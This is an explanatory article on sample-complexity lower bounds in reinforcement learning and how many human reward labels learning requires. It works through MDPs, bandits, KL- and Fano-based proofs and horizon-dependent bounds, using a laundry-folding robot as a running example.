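# How many reward labels reinforcement learning needs: sample-complexity lower bounds and the cost of human feedback

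## Reinforcement learning, reward queries and what is counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In a video game, a few lines of code compute the reward. Nobody has such code for a neatly folded shirt or a helpful answer, so a person has to judge. Developers of large language models depend on such judgements when they tune a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, remark that large, good collections of these judgements are expensive and slow to gather. Theorists have worked out how many observations a learner needs before it acts well, but the observations they count are not always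 human judgements. Most mistakes in using their results come from overlooking this difference.

### States, actions and value in a small task

Suppose a robot puts away laundry. Its gripper is always in one of two states, empty or holding a shirt, and the robot has three actions: reach into the basket, fold, and drop. Reaching with an empty gripper picks up a shirt with probability 0.8. Folding a held shirt earns a reward of 1 and empties the gripper. Dropping it also empties the gripper but earns 0. Every other combination of state and action earns 0 and changes nothing.

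This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state. The robot's MDP has S = 2 and A = 3, so it has six state-action pairs. If the task stops after a fixed number of steps, that number is the horizon H, and one run from start to stop is an episode. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly a different one at each step and possibly at random. Its value is the average total reward it collects.

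If the robot starts with an empty gripper and H = 3, the value of the policy "reach when empty, fold when holding" is easiest to find by working backwards. At the last step, an empty gripper is worth 0 and a held shirt is worth 1. One step earlier, an empty gripper is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and a held shirt is still worth 1 because no time remains to catch and fold a second one. At the start, the value is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and no policy does better. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can compute an optimal policy this way, by dynamic programming, without any data, so learning is needed only when some of those numbers are unknown.

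For tasks with no natural end, theorists multiply a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is below 1. Rewards of at most 1 then add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, and a reward six or seven steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. The 1/(1 − γ) in some formulas and the H in others therefore describe the same difficulty, which is how long an early choice can still matter.

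### Epsilon, delta and the notation for growth

A learner with finite data cannot guarantee an optimal policy, so its guarantee has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible value, and δ is the permitted probability that the learner returns a worse policy than that. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between folding and dropping has a value of 0.48, which is epsilon-optimal for ε = 0.5 but not for ε = 0.2. The sample complexity of a learner is the number of samples it needs to return an epsilon-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Guarantees of this form are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

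Epsilon is in units of total reward, so its meaning depends on how rewards are scaled. ε = 0.2 permits an error of 2 per cent of the range when an episode can earn up to 10, but 20 per cent when authors rescale rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1. Authors also differ on where they measure the error. For learning from episodes, Chen and colleagues measure it from the distribution of start states. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) requires it to be small for every state-action pair at once, which is stricter.

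Theorists state sample complexities as rates of growth. f = O(g) means that f is at most C·g for some constant C that doesn't depend on S, A, H, ε or δ. f = Ω(g) means that f is at least a constant times g, and f = Θ(g) means both. An O bound usually comes with an algorithm that succeeds with that many samples. An Ω bound usually comes from a minimax argument, which shows that with fewer samples every algorithm fails on at least one environment in the class. A tilde over the letter means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors.

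Dropping logarithmic factors is harmless when comparing two algorithms, but less so when budgeting. In their analysis of UCB-VI, a standard algorithm for learning from episodes, Chen and colleagues use the factor ln(1/δ′) with δ′ = δ/(100·S²A²H²K²), where K is the number of episodes. For 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, that logarithm is about 42, and the number of visits needed for a given precision grows in proportion to it. They chose this δ′ to simplify the proof and do not recommend it for practical use. Still, anyone who calculates a budget from a formula with a tilde may be off by a factor of that size, even before accounting for the omitted constants.

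### Transitions and reward labels

A sample can contain a transition and a reward label. A transition is a change such as a robot reaching out with an empty gripper and picking up a shirt. The robot's sensors or a simulator can record it without anyone watching. A reward label is the answer to a reward query, such as "how good was that fold?". Each label takes a person's time unless a program computes the reward. Collecting transitions can be expensive, and in a clinical trial or on a public road it can be dangerous, but it doesn't require anyone to judge what is good or bad.

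Whether a theorem about "samples" counts reward labels depends on the author. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, each call to the environment returns a next state and its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) attaches rewards to both single calls and whole episodes. If a person supplies all those rewards, the sample complexity is a number of human judgements. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the learner knows the entire reward function from the start, so their samples are transitions without rewards, and their main theorems use no reward queries.

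They add that one can relax this assumption without much effect on the statistical limits. This is fair for the total number of samples, but it leaves open how many of those samples need a reward label, which is the main question for someone who pays for labels.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, count environment steps separately from reward labels, and the number of labels is the query complexity. Their learner first explores without any reward and then puts a limited number of queries to a person. They point out that the naive method, which asks for a judgement in every round, makes the two counts equal. They contrast this with experiments by Lee and colleagues (2021), in which agents learned complex tasks from roughly 100 to 1,000 queries and about a million environment steps, or at most one label per thousand steps.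 These experiments give no worst-case guarantee, and the ratio may be quite different on another task, but they show that steps and labels are not interchangeable.

### Free choice, whole episodes or a fixed dataset

The number of samples needed also depends on which samples the learner can get. The least restrictive form of access is a generative model, a simulator that takes any state-action pair and returns a next state. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh first studied it in 1999. The learner can start with a shirt already in the gripper and try the fold a thousand times, without having to reach that state first.

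In the episodic setting, each episode begins in a start state that the learner does not choose. The learner picks a policy and observes the H steps that follow, so K episodes give KH transitions. The robot now sees the result of folding only after it has caught a shirt. In a larger task, the learner does not even know at first which states it can reach or how to reach them.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) notes that for environments with a plain list of states (the "tabular" case), the known sample bounds with and without a generative model nearly coincide. It also proves that the two can differ exponentially when the optimal values are a linear function of d known features and the best action beats the others by a clear gap. In that setting, a polynomial number of samples is enough with a generative model, but a learner confined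 to episodes can need a number exponential in the smaller of d and the episode length H.

With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot choose which data to collect, so coverage matters. The data may be single transitions from an unknown distribution or, as in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), K whole episodes collected with another policy. The paper measures coverage by the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the data. The ratio is 1 for perfect expert data and infinite if the data omit a pair that the optimal policy visits.

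A large dataset can still mislead a learner if it contains few trials of some actions. In one example, two actions have true rewards of 1 and 0, and each observed reward includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The data contain N − 1 trials of the good action and one of the bad. If the learner picks the action with the higher observed average, its expected reward is at least 0.075 below that of the good action, however large N is, because noise sometimes makes the single trial of the bad action look better than the good action's average. The remedy is to lower the estimated reward of any action with few trials.

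Access to labels is separate from access to transitions. Kong and Yang also treat the case in which the transitions are fixed beforehand but a person still answers queries about pairs that the algorithm selects from them. Conversely, a simulator that can jump to any state does not guarantee that a person can judge what happens there, because the person needs something to look at. Kong and Yang's algorithm avoids this problem by drawing its queries from pairs it has already recorded.

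### Exact, noisy, yes-or-no and comparative labels

An exact label gives the reward itself, so a second query about the same state-action pair at the same step adds no information. The number of useful queries therefore cannot exceed the number of entries in the reward table.

A noisy label is the reward plus an error, and averaging repeated labels of the same reward reduces the error slowly. If the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, as Chen and colleagues assume for problems with a single state, the average of n labels has a standard error of 1/√n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

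People often find it easier to call something "good" or "bad" than to give it a number. Kong and Yang model this with a true reward of either 0 or 1 and a person who answers "good" with some probability, which exceeds one half exactly when the true reward is 1. The margin is the distance between that probability and one half. An expert who is right at least 80 per cent of the time gives a margin of at least 0.3. Someone who guesses gives a margin near zero, and no practical number of labels will help. They treat each answer as an independent draw, which is optimistic for a single judge, who will probably repeat the same verdict, mistakes included, when shown the same clip again. Extra labels are more useful if they come from different people, but an error that all of them share still won't average out.

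The last kind is the comparison, in which a person sees two items and names the better one. Here Chen and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, common in work on language models. For rewards r₁ and r₂ the probability that the person prefers the first item is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and rewards that differ by 1 give about 0.73. So if single-step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and enter the formula without rescaling, even the best possible step beats the worst only 73 per cent of the time. Comparisons also give no information about the absolute level of reward, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change any of the probabilities.

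### A good final policy or low regret

How to measure performance depends on what the learner is for. If the robot practises in a laboratory, spoiled shirts do no harm and only the final policy matters. If it learns in customers' homes, every bad episode counts, and the natural measure is regret, which is the difference between the best possible value and the value of the policy played, summed over all K episodes. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) treats finding a good final policy and keeping regret low as distinct goals, and argues that a learner can explore much more aggressively if it doesn't need to collect reward along the way. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) uses another measure, the number of episodes in which the policy played is not epsilon-optimal.

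Many published results bound regret rather than the quality of a final policy. To turn a regret bound into a bound for a final policy, one can run the learner for K episodes and return one of its K policies, chosen uniformly at random. The expected gap between that policy and the best one is the expected regret divided by K. For example, an expected regret of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes gives a policy that is on average 0.1 below the best. Choosing the policy at random requires no further labels.

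"On average" is weaker than "with probability 1 − δ", and the difference costs more than one might guess. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds ε by its mean divided by ε. The average regret must therefore fall to εδ. Suppose the expected regret is at most C√K, a typical form. Then

$$\text{average gap}\le\varepsilon \;\text{ once }\; K\ge\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \Pr(\text{gap}>\varepsilon)\le\delta \;\text{ once }\; K\ge\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

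With δ = 0.1, the second number is a hundred times the first. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the version in expectation. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the version with δ and notes that, for a good regret algorithm, the result is worst-case optimal except in its dependence on δ. It also warns that the regret bound must contain only quantities the learner knows, because K must be fixed in advance.

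Chen and colleagues set δ = 1/log(SAH), and the tilde notation hides the extra factor. For SAH = 5,000, δ is about 0.12 and the hidden factor is about 73. The conversion also exists for comparisons. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves one version for numerical labels and another for a learner that plays two policies per round and is told which did better, with failure probabilities of 2δ and 4δ respectively.

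### The running example

Counts are easier to compare on one fixed case.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| States, S | 100 |
| Actions, A | 5 |
| Horizon, H | 10 steps |
| Rewards | between 0 and 1, possibly different at each step |
| Permitted error, ε | 0.2 |
| Permitted probability of failure, δ | 0.1 |
| Time per label | 10 seconds |

An episode can earn at most 10, so the learner must come within 2 per cent of the range, or 0.02 per step, and may fail in one run out of ten. Because rewards may change from step to step, the reward function is a table of 100 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 numbers. A person who judges every step of one episode gives ten labels, which takes 100 seconds at an assumed ten seconds per label. That assumption is plausible for a short clip but too low for a page of text. A hundred states is also very few, since ten yes-or-no facts about a room already distinguish 1,024.

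## Proving that a number of samples is unavoidable

One algorithm that succeeds with 10,000 samples proves that 10,000 are enough, but proving that 1,000 are too few requires ruling out every possible algorithm, including those not yet invented. To do this, theorists construct two or more environments that call for different answers but produce almost the same observations. Any algorithm will then give nearly the same answers in all of them, so it will often be wrong in at least one. More computing power doesn't help, because the data doesn't contain enough information to tell the environments apart reliably.

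### Telling two coins apart

A learner is given either a fair coin or one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, so the two probabilities of heads differ by ε = 0.1. The learner may toss the coin N times and must then identify which coin it has. Each toss can represent a transition with two possible next states or a noisy yes-or-no reward label.

The likelihood ratio contains all the evidence in the tosses. It is the probability of the observed sequence under the biased coin divided by its probability under the fair one. Each head multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, heads and tails come up about equally often and the two factors nearly cancel, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio drifts down by only about 0.02 per toss, while a single toss moves it up or down by about 0.2. After N tosses, the drift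 is about 0.02N and the random part is about 0.2√N, so the two are equal at N = 100. For a general small ε, the drift is about 2ε² per toss and the random step is about 2ε, so the drift matches the random part after about 1/ε² tosses, and until then chance can easily make a fair coin look biased.

To turn this into a proof, one needs a measure of how much the data can reveal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one observation, when the first distribution is the true one. For coins with heads probabilities p and q it is

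$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Chen and colleagues combine this inequality with two other facts. Divergences of independent observations add up, so N tosses have N times the divergence of one. And if the divergence of the whole dataset is at most β, then every decision rule errs on at least one of the two coins with probability at least

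$$\max\left\{\tfrac14 e^{-\beta},\;\tfrac12\bigl(1-\sqrt{\beta/2}\bigr)\right\}.$$

With q = 1/2 and p = 1/2 + ε, the inequality gives β = 4Nε². A learner that errs with probability at most δ on either coin therefore needs

$$N\;\ge\;\max\left\{\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{4\delta},\;\frac{(1-2\delta)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

For ε = δ = 0.1, the first expression is 23 and the second is 32, so every method needs at least 32 tosses. By a normal approximation, a good test needs about 160. The bound is low by a factor of five, but it grows at the right rate as ε shrinks, quadrupling each time ε is halved. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra tosses, since each tenfold reduction in δ adds only about 58 to the first expression.

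The denominator q(1 − q) is the variance of a toss, and it shrinks when the coin nearly always lands on the same side. By this formula, each toss gives about thirteen times as much evidence of a difference between 0.98 and 0.99 as it does of the same 0.01 difference next to 0.5.

### One state with many actions

A multi-armed bandit is a task with a single state and several actions, each with an unknown average reward. The learner tries actions in any order and then chooses one. In *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved that with A actions, the expected number of tries must be at least of order (A/ε²) log(1/δ) in the worst case. Median elimination, an algorithm Even-Dar and colleagues had published two years earlier, matches this bound up to a constant factor.

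The construction works with any number of actions, and this example uses five. Suppose the learner must return an action whose expected reward is less than 0.05 below the best. In the base environment, action 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, and each of the other four does so with probability 0.5. Each of four alternative environments raises the probability for a different one of those four actions to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The only acceptable answer is action 0 in the base environment and the raised action in each alternative.

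The third alternative differs from the base environment only in the reward for action 3. If the learner tries that action only a few times on average in the base environment, the whole record of what it did and received is almost as probable in one environment as in the other. A learner that reliably names action 0 in the base environment will then name it too often in the third alternative, where action 0 is the wrong answer.

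Mannor and Tsitsiklis make "a few times" exact with a likelihood ratio. They assume that the average number of tries of action 3 is below a threshold proportional to (1/ε²) log(1/(4δ)) and consider three events in the base environment:

- the learner tries action 3 at most four times as often as the threshold;
- close to half of those tries pay;
- the learner names action 0.

Each of the three events has probability at least 3/4, so all three happen with probability above 1/4. When they do, the record is at least 4δ times as probable in the third alternative as in the base environment. The learner therefore names action 0 in the third alternative with probability greater than 4δ × 1/4 = δ, which contradicts the assumption that it fails with probability at most δ. So it must try action 3 more often than the threshold. The same holds for actions 1, 2 and 4. All four requirements apply in the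 same base environment, so the required tries add up, and the bound therefore depends on the number of actions.

A shorter route uses two tools that Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, set out for larger problems. The divergence between two records equals the expected number of tries of the altered action times the divergence of a single try. It is also at least as large as the divergence between the probabilities of any one event in the two environments, such as "the learner names action 0". That event has a probability of at least 1 − δ in the base environment and at most δ in the alternative, hence

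$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{tries of action }3]\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(1-\delta\,\|\,\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.6)}.$$

With δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.76/0.0204, or about 86, so four such actions require about 345 tries. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove their theorem, with its stated constants, only for δ below about 0.005, while this argument also covers larger values.

Both proofs allow the learner to change its plan as results come in. It may drop an action after three bad results or return to it later, because the proofs use only the expected number of tries. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that Anthony and Bartlett's earlier proof for two coins covered only learners that fix the number of tosses in advance.

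Mannor and Tsitsiklis also consider a learner that knows the full list of winning probabilities but not which action has which. The expected number of tries then falls to the order of (A + log(1/δ))/ε². The logarithm no longer multiplies A, but the term A/ε² remains because the learner still has to find the good action among the others.

### Many states with nothing in common

The number of states enters the lower bound when the learner has to solve many bandits at once. Domingues and colleagues describe an earlier hard environment as S bandit problems that the learner plays in parallel. In each state, one action is slightly better than the rest, and it is chosen independently of the best actions in other states. Finding the best action in one state therefore gives the learner no information about the best action in another, so the number of samples needed rises from A/ε² for one bandit to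 SA/ε² for all S.

The number of samples needed is still proportional to S, even if the learner samples some states more than others. Suppose each state needs m samples. If the learner has fewer than Sm/2 in total, at least half of the states get fewer than m. When the error is an average over start states, the learner can tolerate a few wrong choices, but not wrong choices in a fixed share of the states. For instance, if a wrong choice in a state adds a loss of 2ε and all states are equally likely starts, the average loss reaches ε once half of the choices are wrong.

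Requiring the learner to be right in every state changes the term log(1/δ) to log(S/δ), where S is the number of states and δ is the allowed probability of any failure. For example, a learner that fails independently with probability 0.01 in each of 100 states gets all of them right only 37 per cent of the time. To get all of them right 90 per cent of the time, it can fail in each state with a probability of only about 0.001. In this case, log(S/δ) is about three times as large as log(1/δ).

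This argument depends on the states having nothing in common. If the same action were best in every state, the learner could pool its samples from all 100 states and the factor S would disappear. Whoever builds the hard class of environments is free to make the states unrelated.

### How a long horizon amplifies small errors

The bandits so far end after one step. In a longer task, an action can determine whether the agent collects reward for a long time afterwards. In the simplest case, a toss sends the agent permanently to one of two states, one with a reward of 1 at every step and the other with a reward of 0. With a discount factor γ, the good state is worth 1/(1 − γ), so an error of ε(1 − γ) in the probability of reaching it shifts the value by roughly ε. By the two-coin argument, the learner needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε²) tosses per state-action pair. The best known lower bound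 grew with the square of 1/(1 − γ) until Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, found an environment where the number of samples needed grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ).

In the construction, each state offers several actions, and each action always leads to its own separate state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. After each step there, the agent stays with probability p and otherwise moves permanently to a state that gives no reward. The learner has a generative model and already knows the rewards, so it only has to learn how likely the agent is to stay.

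If V is the value of a paying state, then V = 1 + γpV, because the agent receives 1 now and is in the same position at the next step with probability p. Solving for V gives 1/(1 − γp). The action that leads there pays nothing itself and takes one step, so its value is

$$Q=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma p}.$$

The two environments to tell apart have staying probabilities p and p + α, where

$$p=\frac{4\gamma-1}{3\gamma},\qquad \alpha=\frac{2(1-\gamma p)^2\,\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}.$$

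Azar and colleagues chose α so that the two values of Q differ by more than 2ε. No single estimate can then be within ε of both, so a learner that estimates Q to within ε has in effect identified the environment. The numbers for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5 are as follows.

| | Staying probability p | Staying probability p + α |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Probability of leaving at each step | 3.7% | 1.5% |
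| Average number of paying steps | 27 | 66 |
| Value Q of the action | 6.75 | 7.92 |
| Departures expected in 74 transitions | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A difference of α = 0.022 in the staying probability changes Q by 1.17. Near p, a small change in this probability changes Q by γ²/(1 − γp)² times as much, a factor of about 46 here. The factor is large because the agent faces the same probability at every step it remains, so a small error affects Q repeatedly. To estimate Q to within 0.5, the learner must know the staying probability to within about 0.01.

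The two-coin formula gives the number of transitions this takes. The divergence per transition is at most about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{0.022^2}{0.963\times0.037}\approx0.0135,$$

and its inverse is about 74. So the learner needs on the order of 74 transitions per pair, before constants. The last row of the table shows why 74 are barely informative. A learner that sees one departure or none will guess the higher staying probability, and one that sees two or more will guess the lower. This rule is wrong 24 per cent of the time in one environment and 31 per cent in the other. To bring both errors down to about 10 per cent takes roughly 350 transitions. The environment with two permanent states would need only about 20 by the same formula, for values that are 1 apart.

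The third power of 1/(1 − γ) comes out of the same formula. With this choice of p, 1 − γp equals 4(1 − γ)/3. The amplification therefore grows as 1/(1 − γ)², and α has to shrink as (1 − γ)²ε. Its square contributes a fourth power. But p also approaches 1 as γ does, and the variance p(1 − p) shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. A coin that almost always lands on the same side is less noisy, which gives back one power, and the count per pair is

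$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\alpha^2}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

For γ = 0.99 and the same ε of 0.5, the count is about 102,000 transitions instead of 74. Part of this increase comes from the units, since an error of 0.5 is now 0.5 per cent of the range rather than 5 per cent. If ε grows in proportion to the range, two of the three powers of the effective horizon cancel, and the count grows only in proportion to the horizon.

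For N state-action pairs, Azar and colleagues then repeat the argument for many states. If the total number of transitions is too small, at least a sixth of the pairs fall short of the number they need, and the chance of estimating all of those correctly shrinks with each additional pair. The result is a lower bound of order

$$\frac{N}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

The proven constants are much smaller than the worked example suggests. The bound holds however a learner distributes its samples over the pairs. It also applies to learners that can only play out episodes, because a learner with a simulator can generate the same episodes itself. For episodes whose transition probabilities change from step to step, Domingues and colleagues use a different construction, in which the learner must also find the right moment to act.

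Azar and colleagues also proved that this number is sufficient, up to a constant. Their learner draws the same number n of transitions from every pair, replaces the unknown probabilities with the observed frequencies, and computes the optimal values as if the frequencies were exact. A cruder analysis allows an error of order 1/((1 − γ)√n) at each step and adds it up over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the number of samples it requires grows as the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). This overestimates the total error, because the errors can't be at their largest at every step. The total reward never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which limits the variance of the whole sum. By working with this variance, Azar and colleagues reduced the fourth power to a third, which matches their lower bound.

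### From estimating values to choosing actions

Azar and colleagues' lower bound applies to estimating values, which is not always necessary for acting well. In their two environments the staying probability is the same for all rewarding states, p in one environment and p + α in the other. All actions are then equally good, so a learner that only has to act well needs no data. The shared probability is also a problem for the factor N, because a learner that knew the probability was shared could pool its transitions from all the pairs. The argument for many pairs works only if each rewarding state can have its own staying probability.

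Chen and colleagues give a version that avoids both problems. The agent chooses its action in the rewarding state itself, and the action determines the probability that the agent stays there. In the base environment, action 0 has staying probability p + α in every rewarding state, and all other actions have p. Each alternative environment changes one of these states so that one other action has p + α and action 0 has p. With 5 actions and 100 states, one of which is the permanent state without reward, there are 99 × 4 = 396 alternatives.

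With the numbers above, the best action in the state that an alternative changes is worth 8.8, while a policy that keeps choosing another action there is worth only 7.5. This loss of 1.3 exceeds the permitted 0.5, so a policy can be epsilon-optimal in one of these environments only if it picks the best action in every state that gives reward. Such a policy is therefore enough to identify the environment among the 397 candidates.

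To handle so many candidates, Chen and colleagues use Fano's lemma, a result from information theory, to show that any method of identifying the right candidate fails with probability at least 1/4 on at least one of them, unless the average divergence from the base environment exceeds a quarter of the logarithm of the number of alternatives. Each alternative differs from the base in only two state-action pairs, so only data from those two pairs contribute to the divergence. Therefore, if a learner draws at most a small constant times log(SA)/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions from each pair, then in at least one environment it fails, with probability at least 1/4, to return an epsilon-optimal policy.

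The result holds for ε below 1/(32(1 − γ)), which is about 0.31 when γ = 0.9. The worked example uses ε = 0.5, which is outside that range, so it relies on the condition in Azar and colleagues' proof, which allows errors up to about 0.64 for estimating values.

### A hard class can contain easy tasks

Under a minimax bound, algorithms with too few samples may each fail on a different environment in the class, and no single environment makes them all fail. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that for any given set of winning probabilities, a perfect method is to name the best action without trying any. This method works on that one bandit and fails on others. A minimax lower bound is therefore a property of a class of environments, and it is zero for a class with a single, fully specified member.

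With too few samples, an algorithm fails on average across the collection of candidate problems that a proof constructs, not just on a rare one. The bounds that Chen and colleagues take from information theory also hold for the error averaged over all the candidates, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove a similar bound for a bandit drawn at random from a prior distribution. But theorists design these collections to be hard, and nobody has shown that household robots or language models face random draws from them.

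A particular task can need far fewer samples than the hardest task in its class. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also derived a lower bound that depends on the actual winning probabilities, for bandits in which none exceeds 1/2. An action within ε of the best adds on the order of 1/ε² tries to the bound, while an action that is worse by a larger gap adds only one over the square of that gap. (Their formula leaves out actions that are very far behind.) With ε = 0.05 and constants ignored, an action within ε of the best adds 400 tries, and an action that is 0.1 behind adds 100. The laundry robot needs even fewer tries because its rewards are exact, so one fold and one drop of a held shirt are enough to identify the better action.

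The states of a real task also tend to resemble one another. A robot that has learned to fold a blue shirt can apply much of what it learned to a green one, but the construction with S separate bandits rules out such transfer. The agents in the experiments of Lee and colleagues learned complex tasks from 1,000 labels or fewer. This doesn't contradict any of these theorems, because although the tasks have far more than 1,000 states, the states are similar and the agents' neural networks could exploit the similarity.

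A short training run can therefore go well without refuting a lower bound. To show from a large bound that a particular project will be expensive, one has to argue that the task, like the construction, has many states whose best actions are unrelated and actions so close in value that only repeated trials can separate them. If it does, the learner may get no warning that its data were insufficient. The observations look much the same in the environment where its answer is right and in the one where it is wrong, so its estimates may look equally good in both.

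## Choosing the bound that fits the environment

Each lower bound applies to a class of environments, so estimating a sample count requires finding the class that contains the task. For environments whose states can be listed, the class depends mostly on how the task ends and whether the transition probabilities can change during an episode. The bounds for these environments are all products of S, A, some measure of the horizon and 1/ε². Chen and colleagues note that theorists settled these limits very recently, and only for several major kinds of MDP.

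### Tasks with a discount factor

In a discounted task, a learner with a generative model needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions. The plug-in approach, which Azar and colleagues analysed for estimating values, matches this bound. It treats the observed frequencies as exact when planning.

It took longer to prove that the resulting policy is good, because the policy and the estimated environment come from the same data. Planning favours actions whose samples happened to turn out well, and the usual inequalities for averages of independent samples don't cover that. Chen and colleagues use a "leave-one-out" argument. For a given state, they build a copy of the estimated environment that uses no samples from that state. In this copy, an agent that reaches the state stays there for ever and collects a reward that gives the state some value u. If u equals the state's value in the estimated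 environment, all other states also have the same values in both environments. The right u depends on the data, so they check a grid of possible values, and the size of the grid adds to the logarithm in the bound.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the grid. They show that the discrepancy left by substituting a candidate u into the equation for the state's value always increases with u, so it is enough to control the discrepancy at two points, one below the right value and one above. Their bound has the factor log(SA/δ), with no further dependence on γ or ε, and it holds for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ), the largest meaningful error.

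The range of ε matters because a bound that holds only for small ε requires a minimum dataset size. According to Zurek and Chen, a 2013 bound for the plug-in policy held only for ε up to 1/√((1 − γ)S). With 100 states, five actions and γ = 0.9, that limit is about 0.32, where the formula gives 5 million transitions. The theorem gave no guarantee for smaller datasets. A 2020 result extended the range to 1/√(1 − γ), or about 3.2, which corresponds to 50,000 transitions. The full range of ε goes down to 5,000 transitions, or ten per state-action pair.

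The lower bound of Azar and colleagues needs a correction. Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof in the 2013 journal version, and the 2012 paper uses the same argument. One gap is that the pairs share a staying probability, so samples from one pair give information about the others. The proof also treats the errors at different pairs as independent given the number of samples from each, which can fail if a learner uses earlier results to decide where to sample next.

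Zurek and Chen's replacement bound applies to finding a good policy and includes the factor log(SA/δ), but it covers only learners that fix the number of samples from each state-action pair in advance. For adaptive learners, they cite a 2020 lower bound by Feng and colleagues that has log(1/δ) instead. With 500 pairs and δ = 0.1, the two logarithms are 8.5 and 2.3. The cubic dependence on the effective horizon therefore holds for both kinds of learner, and a factor of up to about four remains unresolved for adaptive learners in this example.

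### Tasks that end after H steps

If the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the learner needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. The environment Domingues and colleagues use to prove this shows where the three powers of H come from. The agent begins in a waiting state and can leave at any of roughly H/3 moments. It then moves down a tree of states to a leaf and picks an action there, which leads to a good state or a bad state. The two are equally likely, except that one combination of moment, leaf and action makes the good state slightly more likely. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step from a fixed step late enough that the agent loses no reward by waiting.

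There are on the order of HSA combinations of step, state and action, and each episode tests only one. The good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so a difference of about ε/H in the probability of reaching it is enough to matter. By the two-coin argument, testing each combination takes about H²/ε² episodes, which gives a total of about H³SA/ε². If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode, the learner doesn't have to find the right step, and the bound drops to H²SA/ε².

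The proof requires ε to be at most H/24, H to be at least 4, and the tree to be no deeper than a third of the horizon. The last condition limits S to roughly A^(H/3). Domingues and colleagues note that with deeper trees, the bound becomes exponential in H.

BPI-UCBVI, an algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2020, has been named as the method that matches the lower bound. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* gives a matching bound in expectation for all ε up to H, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a generative model, Chen and colleagues give a bound of H³/ε² transitions, times a logarithm, for every combination of state, action and step, or H⁴SA/ε² transitions in total without the logarithm. An episode contains H transitions, so this total is equivalent to H³SA/ε² episodes, which agrees with the online bound.

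### Tasks without an end

A robot that folds laundry all day has no last step and no reason to discount future reward. Its natural objective is the average reward per step, and ε is then the error in that average. The span of the bias function replaces the horizon in the bound. The bias of a state is the extra total reward, beyond the long-run average, that the agent can expect from starting there. The span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias.

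The laundry robot needs 1.25 steps on average to catch a shirt and one more to fold it. It earns a reward of 1 every 2.25 steps on average, or 4/9 per step. Starting with a shirt in the gripper is worth 5/9 more than starting empty, so the span is 5/9. When the span is large, one bad move can lose the agent a lot of reward before it recovers.

Zurek and Chen prove that when the span is at least 1, the number of transitions needed is of order (SA × span/ε²) × log(SA/δ). Their method plans with a discount factor even though the task has none. The effective horizon grows as the square root of the number of samples per state-action pair, so the distortion from discounting shrinks at the same rate as the statistical error. Because the horizon grows with the data, every earlier bound of this kind had an extra logarithm of the sample size, which removing γ from the logarithm in the discounted case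 eliminates.

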